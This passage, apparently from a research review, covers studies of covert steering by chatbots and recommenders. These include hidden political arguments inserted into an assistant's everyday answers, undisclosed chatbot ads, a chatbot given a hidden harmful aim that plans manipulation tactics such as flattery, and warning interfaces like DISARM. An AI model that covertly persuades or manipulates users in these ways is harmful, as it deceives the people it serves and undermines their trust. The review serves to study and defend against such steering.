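That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Part of the reason may be length, since the sentences naming UBI came to a median of 54 words in a hidden-argument conversation and 212 in the open one. A passing remark in an answer about rent is also easier to ignore than a conversation devoted to UBI. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings to bring up UBI received more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but their views moved no further.

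Velez and colleagues describe reasons the effects could be smaller or larger outside their study. They tested one issue on which few people have firm opinions, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary use might produce even smaller effects. But they deliberately gave the assistant a restrained instruction, and a determined company could also train the model to be more persuasive or give it slanted sources. Participants had also used the assistant for only about four weeks before the arguments began, whereas many people have used their usual chatbot for much longer.

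### What the users noticed

People who received the hidden arguments were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them. The difference was 0.128 SD, or 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues conclude that participants noticed even a restrained attempt. The result supports that conclusion for the group as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that any one user noticed.

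If answers roughly follow a bell curve, the difference between two groups in standard deviations can serve as d′. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of people who used the ordinary assistant agreed that it was trying to persuade them. A d′ of 0.128 would then mean that about 24% of people who got the hidden arguments agreed, and 20 of every 24 who did would have suspected the ordinary assistant too. With a d′ of 1.55, about 76% of people in the open conversation would have agreed.

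The figure is low partly because many people received no argument and so had nothing to notice. If only those who received one became more suspicious, dividing by exposure as before would give a difference of about 0.25 SD for them, which is still small. These questions were added to the study late and the results are exploratory, though the researchers registered the questions before the final survey opened.

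The hidden arguments didn't measurably reduce trust. Stated trust was 0.026 SD higher in the hidden-argument group, well within the range of chance. But this group was 0.113 SD less willing both to keep using the assistant and to recommend it to a friend.

It is unclear why people's willingness to use the assistant again fell while their trust didn't. They may have found the mentions of UBI irrelevant or tiresome without thinking the assistant was dishonest. The survey asked about persuasion and future use separately, so its results can't show whether suspicion caused the reluctance.

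The two groups sent similar numbers of messages, differing by an estimated four per person over the whole treatment period. This is weak evidence that people would have kept using the assistant without pay, because the researchers were paying both groups to use it.

### Is stronger steering easier to notice?

Velez and colleagues argue that a company seeking larger effects would need to raise politics more often or argue harder, either of which would make its effort easier to detect. Their main results fit this argument, since the open conversation moved attitudes about ten times as far as the hidden arguments and raised the sense of being persuaded by about twelve times as much. If this pattern held generally, users would have some natural protection, because the steering most likely to change their minds would also be the most likely to make them wary.

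But the two treatments differed in much more than strength. People in one had a single conversation about UBI and rated it immediately afterwards, while people in the other received eight weeks of help with everyday tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if a company gradually made hidden arguments stronger.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that hidden steering can shift attitudes more than the UBI result implies. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, they confidentially instructed it to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms. It gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, about five times the effect of the hidden UBI arguments, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.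 By the final survey, about nine weeks after the instruction ended, the effect had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer statistically significant.

The assistant never revealed its slant, but it could argue at length because the conversation was already about social media. This is realistic, since someone who asks a chatbot whether to let a child have an Instagram account has already raised the topic. The reported results concern attitudes, so they don't show how many people noticed that the assistant's arguments were one-sided.

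The advertising experiment fits a simple trade-off less well. The products appeared far more often than UBI did, yet many users took them for ordinary suggestions, and the best-rated chatbot was one that advertised without disclosing it. A likely reason is that the products often fitted the request. A diet app, for example, is a plausible suggestion for someone planning a diet. Users are less likely to expect UBI in an answer about a household budget, particularly when the assistant argues for the side they already reject.

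People may notice content that is out of place more readily than content that influences them strongly. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The claims were conspicuous whether or not they persuaded anyone. The advertising that annoyed people most was also out of place, such as product links in a cover letter.

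A more capable model seems able to influence people more without becoming more obvious. Participants using GPT-3.5 with ads felt the most negative about the products, and one described the chatbot as more of a salesperson. With GPT-4o, people felt better about the products and were more likely to report being influenced. The groups were too small to measure this well, but Tang and colleagues expect ads from more capable chatbots to be harder to detect.

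The two chatbot studies also differ in what they measured. Velez and colleagues compared participants' attitudes with those of a control group, while the advertising experiment relied mainly on how people rated the answers and what they said had influenced them. A user can like an answer that contains an ad without buying the product or thinking better of it. The advertising experiment is therefore good evidence that people can fail to recognise commercial steering, but weaker evidence that such steering works as well as an open argument.

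Small effects can still be worthwhile to whoever is doing the steering. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* found that people's ratings shifted roughly in proportion to the change in the predicted rating, so even a small alteration should have some effect. If a shop raised a prediction by 0.2 stars, few customers could tell, and at the rate measured for jokes their ratings would rise by about 0.07 points. That is trivial for one customer but might affect sales across a million. Getting caught would weaken the effect, however, because it also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was.

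A political campaign might also be content with a small effect, since 0.034 standard deviations could matter in a close election. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders could look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. An auditor with thousands of replies can see patterns that a user can't see in a handful.

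Ranked feeds are harder for users to judge, because every post may be genuine and the steering comes from which posts are shown. Users can't see what was left out. In the experiment that reranked hostile posts on X, most participants noticed no difference, which suggests that a feed can measurably influence users without most of them realizing it.

### False alarms

There is much less evidence about how often people suspect systems that are not steering them. The interviews about recommenders include likely examples, such as the user who thought every new restaurant in the list had paid to be there. But interviewers can't calculate a false-alarm rate without knowing which recommendations were paid for.

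The controlled experiments come closer to an answer because the researchers knew which systems were steering. Tang and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot was advertising to them or trying to manipulate them. The share who said yes among the 57 participants who used a version with no ads would be a false-alarm rate. Velez and colleagues' control group supplies a similar baseline, but a difference of 0.128 SD shows only how far apart the two groups were. Nearly everyone in both groups could have been suspicious, or hardly anyone in either.

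The way researchers ask can also create suspicion. In the advertising experiment, most participants began to view the ads negatively only after the survey turned to products and advertising. A direct question such as "Was it trying to persuade you?" may raise the hit rate by helping people recognise something they half noticed. It may also lead people with an honest chatbot to reinterpret an innocent suggestion as persuasion. Velez and colleagues' consent form warned everyone that they might encounter persuasive information, which could have raised suspicion in both groups. Ordinary users get no such warning unless a service discloses its intent.

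False alarms matter most when steering is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 shops rig their recommendations, and a customer suspects half of these but also 20% of the honest shops. The customer will suspect 50 rigged shops and 180 honest ones, so less than a quarter of those suspicions will be correct. If 500 of the shops were rigged and the customer suspected the same share of each kind, about 71% of the suspicions would be correct.

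## What happens to trust once people see the steering?

In most chatbot experiments on steering, participants have to work out for themselves whether the chatbot is steering them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface called DISARM that exposes manipulation during the conversation. They had 488 people in the United States ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Of these, 238 used the chatbot with DISARM and 250 used it without.

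Each participant first rated how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100, then chose one of a few topics on which they had given low ratings. They exchanged seven to ten messages with the chatbot and then rated the statement on that topic again. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the chatbot might nudge them towards risky decisions. Before each reply, it planned which tactic to use, if any, from a list of 17 that included flattery and appeals to authority. It pushed less when the person resisted.

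After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, every reply that used a manipulative tactic had a small tag naming the type of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social. Anyone who clicked on the reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might be influencing them and its hidden aim.

People without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The percentage is inexact because participants discussed statements they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little on a second try anyway. That would affect both groups equally, so it wouldn't change the 12-point difference between them. Both groups also became about 11 points more confident in their answers.

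These warnings were unrealistically good, because DISARM took them from the chatbot's own plan. An independent tool would have to infer the tactics from the text, and would sometimes be wrong. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies, two of the researchers agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs.

The experiment can't show how much harm wrong warnings would do, because no group talked to an honest chatbot. People might have distrusted good advice just as much if DISARM had attached the same tags to it.

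### Which kinds of trust fell

Before revealing the hidden aim, the researchers asked both groups to rate the chatbot and its advice from 1 to 7.

| Rating | No warnings | Warnings | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| Had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
| Sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 | −0.76 |
| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
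| Plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

In Mayer and colleagues' model, good intentions correspond roughly to benevolence, ethics and sincerity to integrity, and capability to ability. Benevolence and integrity fell most, which is unsurprising because the warnings were about motives. Some participants may simply have been repeating the warnings they had just read. But capability also fell, by a full point, although nothing in the warnings suggested that the chatbot was unskilled. People seem to find it hard to see an adviser as capable once they doubt its honesty.

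Participants' intention to rely on the chatbot fell less than their ratings of its character. The wording of the question may be one reason, since someone could reject the chatbot's main recommendation and still plan to use a minor tip. Smith and colleagues didn't check what participants did afterwards.

At the end, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim and asked about the advice again. Among people who had seen no warnings, the intention to follow it fell from 4.24 to 3.63, still higher than the 3.23 the warned group reported before learning the full story. Perhaps the warnings helped people reject bad arguments immediately, while the unwarned group had already accepted some and kept believing them. The warnings may also have been more convincing than the later disclosure because they pointed to particular phrases. Someone who learns from a news story that their chatbot has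 been steering them is more like a person in the unwarned group, and may go on believing some of what it told them.

Trust in a recommender's ability behaves a little differently. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) had thirty people listen to songs after a recommender predicted whether they would like each one. One version was right 80% of the time, another 50% and a third 20%. People's trust already matched these accuracies when the researchers first asked about it, after ten songs, and then stayed about the same.

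The predictions also influenced how much people said they liked the songs. A "dislike" prediction lowered ratings of songs that people had previously said they liked by 0.78 points on a nine-point scale. Such predictions lowered ratings about a quarter of a point more when they came from the most accurate version than from the least accurate. For "like" predictions, accuracy made no significant difference. Losing trust in a recommender's ability may therefore weaken only some of its influence, at least in a small laboratory study. Nobody suggested to these listeners that the recommender had an agenda, so the result is little evidence about trust in its motives.

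### Arguing, redirecting and going along

Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages from people in the warned group into 16 kinds of response, in five broad categories.

| What the person did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Continued without resisting | 40.5% |
| Argued with the content | 28.4% |
| Tried to change how the chatbot was helping | 24.0% |
| Expressed disbelief, unease or anger | 7.0% |
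| Challenged its motives | 4.6% |

People who argued with the content of the chatbot's advice usually questioned its logic or explained why it didn't suit them. Those who tried to change the chatbot's approach asked for specifics or other options, or refused a suggestion. One asked, "could you stop pushing the paid apps". Direct accusations were rare, even though people had evidence from DISARM to support them.

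The count is weak evidence that many people ignored the warnings, because it includes messages they sent before the first warning appeared. Conversations averaged about eight messages, and a good part of those came before the warning, so the share of messages without resistance was probably lower afterward. The researchers also didn't sort the unwarned group's messages, which would have shown how much people argue with a manipulative chatbot without a warning.

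People who went along with the chatbot more often moved further towards its position, with a correlation of 0.28. Those who more often expressed disbelief or unease moved less (−0.22), as did those who argued with the content (−0.13). Challenging the chatbot's motives was not reliably correlated with which way people moved. These correlations don't show that arguing protected anyone, because people who were hard to persuade in the first place probably argued more.

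### When a chatbot seems to favour the other party

Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves affordable housing. Each had a short conversation about one of these beliefs with ChatGPT, which was told to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

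Some participants first read a warning, the wording of which is in the study's preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). The lighter warning told Republicans that chatbots learn from a lot of left-leaning material and might be subtly biased as a result. Democrats read the same warning about right-leaning material. The heavier warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a real photograph of him with a politician from the other party. The added material was all true, but the choice of facts made OpenAI look hostile to each group's own party.

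Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The reduction was 0.93 points after the lighter warning and 0.86 after the heavier one. The reduction after the heavier warning was 28% smaller than with no warning (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the heavier warning.

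A fourth group read only that AI systems can be biased in general and are not "definitive sources of truth". This warning had almost no effect on how far the chatbot shifted their views. People seem to discount a chatbot when they think it is biased against their own side, and care much less about bias in the abstract.

As in the DISARM experiment, suspicious people argued. Those who read the heavier warning wrote more, disputed more of what the chatbot told them, and showed little sign of disengaging. The chatbot still kept most of its persuasive effect, perhaps partly because it had truthful arguments, which remain good even if the reader dislikes the source.

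The 78% and 28% figures aren't directly comparable because they measure the effects of different warnings. DISARM warned people repeatedly about actual manipulation, while DiGiuseppe and Robison gave a single advance warning about a political slant. Their chatbot had a persuasive purpose that participants couldn't see, but its instructions didn't favour either party. Suspicion kept people in the DISARM experiment from adopting harmful beliefs, but it kept some of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants from dropping mistaken ones.

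### Does distrust spread to other AI systems?

People also rated AI assistants in general before and after the DISARM experiment, on four questions, each scored from 1 to 7. Average ratings fell on all four questions in both groups.

| AI assistants in general | No warnings, before and after | Warnings, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Give useful, competent advice | 5.26 to 5.04 | 5.22 to 4.84 |
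| Have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 to 4.54 | 4.61 to 4.18 |
| Are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 to 4.52 | 4.83 to 4.26 |
| Would act on their advice without checking | 3.29 to 2.99 | 3.47 to 3.07 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that exposure to a manipulative chatbot reduced trust in AI whether or not people saw warnings. That goes a little too far, because they told both groups about the manipulation before asking the second set of questions, and being told could explain the entire fall in trust in the unwarned group. The study also had no group that used an honest chatbot, so it is hard to say how much trust would have changed after any half-hour study full of questions about trust.

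The warnings made a significant difference to only one of the four answers, the one about users' best interests. The score for that answer fell by 0.43 points with warnings and by 0.06 without them. This fits the results for the individual chatbot, where doubts about its motives were among the largest effects.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that distrust spread somewhat. Their heavier warning lowered general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 SD and willingness to use AI again to challenge one's own opinions by 0.20 SD. These effects are small, and both experiments measured them within minutes.

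Some distrust can reasonably spread from one company to others. Someone who discovers that one shop's recommender favours high-margin products has learned something about what shops are able and willing to do. But the more distrust spreads, the less any one company gains by behaving well.

### Why trust can fall faster than it returns

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user is 90% sure that a shop's recommender is honest. An honest recommender shows a suspicious item 5% of the time, perhaps an overpriced product that doesn't suit the user. One that is steering people does so 30% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the effect of each item:

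New odds of honesty = old odds × (chance of the item if honest ÷ chance of the item if steering)

A customer's confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. A suspicious item multiplies the odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or one sixth, which lowers them to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A second suspicious item lowers them to 0.25 to 1, or 20%, so the customer is now more suspicious than confident.

Ordinary good items help much less. An honest recommender shows them 95% of the time, but a steering one shows them 70% of the time, so each multiplies the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36. Raising the odds from 0.25 back to 9, a 36-fold increase, takes twelve good items in a row. Even an honest recommender will occasionally show another suspicious item by chance, and each one cancels about six good ones, so recovery would take about eighteen or nineteen items on average.

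The user in this example is being fair. Good items are weak evidence against steering, because a recommender built to steer people also has to be useful most of the time, or they would stop looking at it. Recovery takes even longer if the user thinks a dishonest company will be more careful once people suspect it. If the user now expects a steering recommender to show good items 90% of the time, it takes 67 good items in a row to restore the original confidence.

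People appear to judge each other in a similar way. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) explain that most people believe honest people don't steal, but that thieves behave honestly when it suits them. On that view, one theft is strong evidence of dishonesty and a day without theft is only weak evidence of honesty. The reverse is true of skill, where one success counts for more than several failures, because a good batter often strikes out but a bad one rarely hits a home run.

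By the same arithmetic, a few good recommendations can quickly restore trust in a recommender's skill. Suppose a skilled recommender finds something the user loves 30% of the time, and a poor one only 5%. Two such finds would raise a user's confidence in its skill from 20% to 90%. A music app that has been getting someone's taste wrong can win them back in an evening, but picking good songs isn't enough to restore trust in an app that has hidden paid promotion in its playlists.

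### Apologies, denials and promises

Kim and colleagues tested what people can say to win back trust. They asked 200 students to imagine hiring a tax accountant and showed them a video of a job interview. The interviewer mentioned a rumour that the applicant had filed an incorrect tax return in her last job. Depending on the version, she had supposedly misunderstood the tax rules or done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

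The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The two "accusation" columns come from a pilot with 71 other students, who rated her before and after hearing the rumour but didn't see her respond.

| What students rated | Before accusation | After accusation | After apology | After denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her competence, if she had misunderstood the rules | 5.64 | 2.68 | 4.56 | 4.46 |
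| Her integrity, if she had done it on purpose | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |

An apology for deliberate cheating did little good because it confirmed that she was someone who cheats, while a denial left room for doubt. When the rumour was about her knowledge, students rated her about equally competent whether she apologised or denied it, but they thought she had more integrity if she apologised (5.32 against 4.27). No response fully repaired the damage shown in the table.

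The error on the tax return was the same in every version, so the difference came from how people interpreted it. Bad recommendations are often open to interpretation too. When users of the Chinese local-services platform saw a terrible restaurant near the top, some wondered whether the system had failed or had put it there for profit. If Kim and colleagues' results carry over, an apology would help with users who think the system failed and could make things worse with those who suspect a profit motive.

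A company that has been steering its users might therefore be tempted to deny it. In a second experiment, with 444 students, an official investigation then found the applicant guilty or innocent. When she had cheated, students rated her integrity no lower if she had lied about it than if she had confessed (2.72 against 2.63), but they were much less willing to hire her (2.82 against 4.07). Denial was clearly the better choice only when she was innocent.

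*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found in laboratory studies in two countries that staying silent was a poor response to both kinds of accusation. Silence neither disputes guilt, as a denial would, nor offers hope of improvement, as an apology would.

Most of the newer experiments on machines involve robots. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes work in which Esterwood and Robert tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations after a robot had repeatedly let people down. None fully repaired trust in the robot's integrity, and none brought trust back to where it had started. The paper also describes a study in which a robot disobeyed a person and then explained why. Blaming outside circumstances restored the most trust, and blaming a failure of integrity restored the least. Companies therefore have an incentive to blame outside circumstances even when they are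 at fault.

Denial seems to work less well for robots than it did for the accountant. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that denial sometimes did worse than no response, while apologies in which the robot accepted responsibility did better. This is probably because people usually see the robot fail, so they know the denial is false. A ranked feed is closer to the accountant's case, because outsiders can rarely check what the feed did.

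*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that an explanation combined with an apology is among the most effective responses to a robot's failures. But *WSM-Aware HRI* cites research in which apologies, explanations and promises all became less effective as failures accumulated, and in which a broken promise reduced trust more than a simpler response would have. A shop that promises after a scandal to keep paid placement out of its recommendations may therefore end up less trusted if it breaks that promise than if it had never made it.

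*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared a routine chatbot apology with an empathic one and one that explained what had gone wrong. People preferred the explanation except when the chatbot had given a sexist reply. In that case, the explanation sounded like an excuse, and some thought the chatbot was blaming its training data. People may accept outside circumstances as an explanation when a robot disobeys an instruction, but they seem to want a chatbot that has wronged them to admit it. The study asked which apology people liked, though, and someone can like an apology without trusting the chatbot again.

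## Do people who distrust a recommender stop using it?

In January 2026 TikTok's American business changed owners, and within days many users were claiming that its video feed hid political posts. Daily use dipped by a few percent and had mostly recovered by early February. It is hard to say how much of the dip came from distrust of the feed, because several other things went wrong for TikTok that week.

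### TikTok's new owners

After the US government threatened to ban TikTok because of its Chinese ownership, a joint venture took over the app's American operations on 22 January. According to Silver Lake's announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX and the software company Oracle hold 15% each, TikTok's Chinese parent ByteDance keeps 19.9%, and smaller investors own the rest. The venture took charge of content moderation for American users and announced that it would retrain the recommender on their data. Users therefore knew that new people would change the feed, but not how.

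TikTok introduced new US terms on 23 January. Duong and Naidu (2026), in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, report that the privacy policy now covered people's interactions with AI features and with websites they opened inside the app. Many people who deleted TikTok objected to a passage saying that it may collect data such as "citizenship or immigration status", but CNBC found similar wording in a version from August 2024. People seem to have read an old clause differently because TikTok had new owners, much as Friestad and Wright's model of persuasion knowledge would predict.

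On 24 January Alex Pretti died in a shooting in Minneapolis, and many people tried to post videos about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) activity there. A data centre failed the next day. Tubefilter's *Censorship claims, investigations, and alternate apps* (2026) describes users who could not upload videos, including the comedian Meg Stalter, whose video criticised ICE. The venture blamed the data centre, but many users blamed the owners, whom they associated with President Trump. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review.

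### How many people left

TikTok uninstalls rose by nearly 150% in the five days after the deal, according to figures that the data firm Sensor Tower gave CNBC. EMARKETER's *TikTok uninstalls surge 150% after app's US takeover* adds that use stayed roughly flat. Both can be true because few people delete a popular app on an ordinary day. If 40,000 Americans normally deleted TikTok each day (an invented number), a 150% rise would bring that to 100,000. Over five days, an extra 300,000 people would delete the app, about 0.3% of its daily American users.

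Another data firm, Similarweb, did find a dip. It estimated that TikTok's daily US users fell from a typical 92 million to between 86 and 88 million, a drop of 4% to 7%, then returned to about 90 million by 4 February, recovering at least half the loss (Gülen, 2026, *TikTok US usage rebounds to 90 million after ownership transition*). Both firms estimate use from outside TikTok, so a disagreement of a few percent between them isn't surprising.

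Rival apps grew quickly from almost nothing. US downloads of UpScrolled, a social app, rose more than tenfold in a week, and Fortune (2026) reported on a popular Reddit post that read "R.I.P. TikTok, 2016–2026". But Digital Watch's *User activity stabilises as TikTok recovers from transition disruption* puts UpScrolled's peak at 138,500 users, far fewer than the four to six million people missing from TikTok each day. Most of those people were probably using larger platforms or waiting for TikTok to work again.

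### Was TikTok hiding political posts?

Newsom's office said that it had "independently confirmed instances" of TikTok suppressing content critical of Trump. Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts* reports that the office had tried to send a private message containing the word "Epstein" and received a warning that the message might break TikTok's rules. An outage doesn't obviously explain that warning, but it concerned a private message, so it isn't evidence about which videos the recommender was promoting.

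*Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, by Guinaudeau, Rutherford and six colleagues, uses view counts from more than 100,000 videos to compare topics such as ICE, Pretti, Trump and Epstein with recipes and the Oscars. The Public's Radio quotes their finding that posts on all of these topics "dropped to almost zero" around the outage, after which views began to recover. This fits a general failure much better than political censorship, although the researchers said they could not be definitive.

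A general failure could still have looked like censorship to each person affected. In a representative US survey from 2022, 44% of people who thought a platform had secretly reduced their reach (a "shadow ban") based this on a drop in their own engagement figures, the most common sign. In late January, anyone who posted about ICE and applied this test would have found a drop. To see that politics wasn't the cause, they would have had to check whether engagement had also fallen on non-political posts, such as recipe videos.

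The survey figure comes from *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026), which reports a later audit. Every hour from 3 to 28 April 2026, Ibrahim and Girmay recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics: Trump, Israel and Palestine, and immigration enforcement. They divided views by follower numbers to compare large and small accounts.

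Treating every hourly reading as separate evidence produced a highly statistically significant gap in reach between the political sides. But a video's view count at three o'clock nearly repeats its count at two o'clock. To test the hourly method, Ibrahim and Girmay randomly shuffled the political labels among the accounts, which removes any real connection between politics and reach. The method still produced a significant gap 95% of the time. When they used one value per account, the false positive rate fell to about 4%, and the gap in the real data disappeared.

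For Trump coverage, the April audit compared 17 accounts on one side with 14 on the other. If someone picked one account from each side at random, the pro-Trump account would have the greater reach about 54% of the time, close to a coin toss. But the estimate is very uncertain, and the data would also fit a true figure of 70%, which a creator on the losing side would have good reason to resent. The immigration comparison included only eleven accounts, too few to support a conclusion on the topic that had caused most of the trouble. The audit also can't show what the feed did in January.

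*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* found evidence of a political lean in 2024, when ByteDance still owned the whole app. TikTok showed automated accounts set up as Democratic videos attacking their own party 14.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% for Republican ones. The protest came more than a year later, with the new owners, so it doesn't seem to have been a response to this lean.

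### Too many reasons to leave at once

Many of the people who deleted TikTok quoted its privacy policy, and EMARKETER also points to faults in the app and the owners' conservative politics. Some users might have left because their videos kept failing to upload, without suspecting anything, or because they disliked the owners, even if the feed had worked perfectly. The reasons also reinforced one another, since a failed upload looks more like censorship to someone who already distrusts the company.

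The outage reduced use directly as well, because people can't watch videos that won't load. Repairing the data centre would have brought many of them back whatever they thought of the algorithm. So the dip and recovery in use don't show that suspicion drove people away or that trust later returned.

An experiment can separate these causes by changing only one of them. In the eight-week chatbot study, for example, hidden arguments made people slightly less willing to continue without measurably lowering their trust. TikTok's owners changed and its servers failed in the same month, January, and there is no comparison case in which only the owners changed.

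### Facebook's emotional contagion study

An earlier scandal at Facebook is easier to interpret, because no outage or change of owner came with it. For one week in January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. They left out some friends' posts containing positive words for one group, and some containing negative words for another. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The effects were tiny, at most about 0.02 standard deviations.

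The researchers published their results in June 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, which caused an outcry. They had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as consent, but hardly anyone thought they had agreed to an experiment on their mood. The journal printed an expression of concern, and Facebook later introduced a stricter review process for its research. In *Unexpected expectations*, Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2020) studied readers' comments on news stories about the experiment. Some commenters objected to being treated like laboratory animals, and some worried about what else Facebook could do with the same power. Others thought anyone surprised by the experiment was naive.

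This time users were right to be suspicious, and the company had published the evidence itself. Yet Facebook reported an average of 829 million daily users in June 2014 and 864 million in September. Growth in other countries could hide some departures in the US and Europe, where most of the angriest users probably were. But if knowing that a feed had been used to alter people's moods were enough to make most users leave, the total should have fallen.

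### Why people stay

Some people who distrust TikTok keep using it partly because they want entertainment, and enjoying a comedy clip takes very little trust in whoever chose it. Pew Research Center's *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026) reports that 95% of adult users come for entertainment, and 81% call it a major reason.

Better owners are also not enough to make a new app a good replacement. It has no data on a viewer's tastes, and the people they like to watch may not be on it. Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter of American adult TikTok users made 98% of the publicly accessible videos, so a viewer who leaves without them loses nearly everything they came for. The easiest alternative is a large platform that already has data on the viewer, such as Instagram Reels, but somebody who distrusts TikTok's algorithm may also distrust Meta's.

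Habit can also keep people using a recommender they distrust. About one in five American teenagers told Pew Research Center that they were on TikTok "almost constantly". For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid people to cut down on social media temporarily. The participants still used it less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if their use was habitual. Many also chose to set limits on their own future use when given the option. From these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If people watch more than they want to, their viewing time is a poor guide to what they think of the feed. Staying on TikTok didn't even require a decision, since users never had to switch to a new app, as Techdirt pointed out in July 2026.

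Other people stay because they see no point in leaving. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow call this resignation. They consider it a reasonable response and say companies encourage it with jargon and misleading labels. In an earlier survey of 1,506 American adults, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) found that 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little.

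That research concerns personal data, so applying it to steering is an extrapolation. It seems plausible for someone like the user of the Chinese local-services platform who assumed that most platforms' recommendations contained unreliable advertising. A person who believes this gains nothing by switching, and their continued use would look the same as satisfaction in a company's figures.

### Training the feed

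Some people who distrust a feed try to manage it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and told some listeners that its algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they behaved strategically on real platforms. Some said they ignored things they enjoyed so that the algorithm wouldn't show them too many more.

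People also try to influence recommendations for the sake of others. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. On TikTok, readers have organised campaigns to engage with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses them. This can work in principle, since many recommenders predict one person's tastes from the behaviour of similar people.

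Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a website where readers record and rate books. They first trained a recommender on readers' real choices, and it mostly offered popular books, even to people with unusual tastes. They then altered the data as if 80% of the mainstream readers had joined a campaign for ten niche books. Recommendations improved considerably for the readers who wanted such books, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A real campaign would struggle to recruit close to 80% of mainstream readers, so the result shows that the method can work at a very large scale but provides little evidence about the campaigns people actually run.

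In their mathematical model, a successful protest campaign benefits the platform it targets if that platform values engagement for its own sake, because participants like and watch more than they otherwise would. Someone who boosts ICE videos every evening because they think TikTok is suppressing them will appear in its data as an unusually keen user.

### What usage figures can show

Similarweb's counts of daily users are hard to reconcile with a lasting mass departure from TikTok. But these are net figures, so departures and returns can cancel out. The data firm Apptopia measures churn, the share of an app's monthly users who then go 30 days without opening it. TikTok's American churn was 47% higher in December 2025 than in January, while its monthly users fell by an average of only 0.7%. Apptopia assumes that many of the people who left came back later.

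The number of daily users also doesn't show what people use an app for. Pew Research Center found that 55% of adult TikTok users regularly get news there. If half of these people stopped believing the news they saw but kept watching the comedy, they would have lost trust where steering could do the most harm, yet the number of daily users would stay the same and time spent might not change much.

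More detailed viewing records would help. If people began skipping political videos after a scandal but watched as much comedy as before, that would suggest they had become wary of the feed's political recommendations, though they might just be tired of politics. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the same people what they thought of the feed before and after the scandal, and match their answers to what they watched. Companies have the viewing records and could run such a survey inside the app.

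## Does it help to tell users that a system is trying to persuade them?

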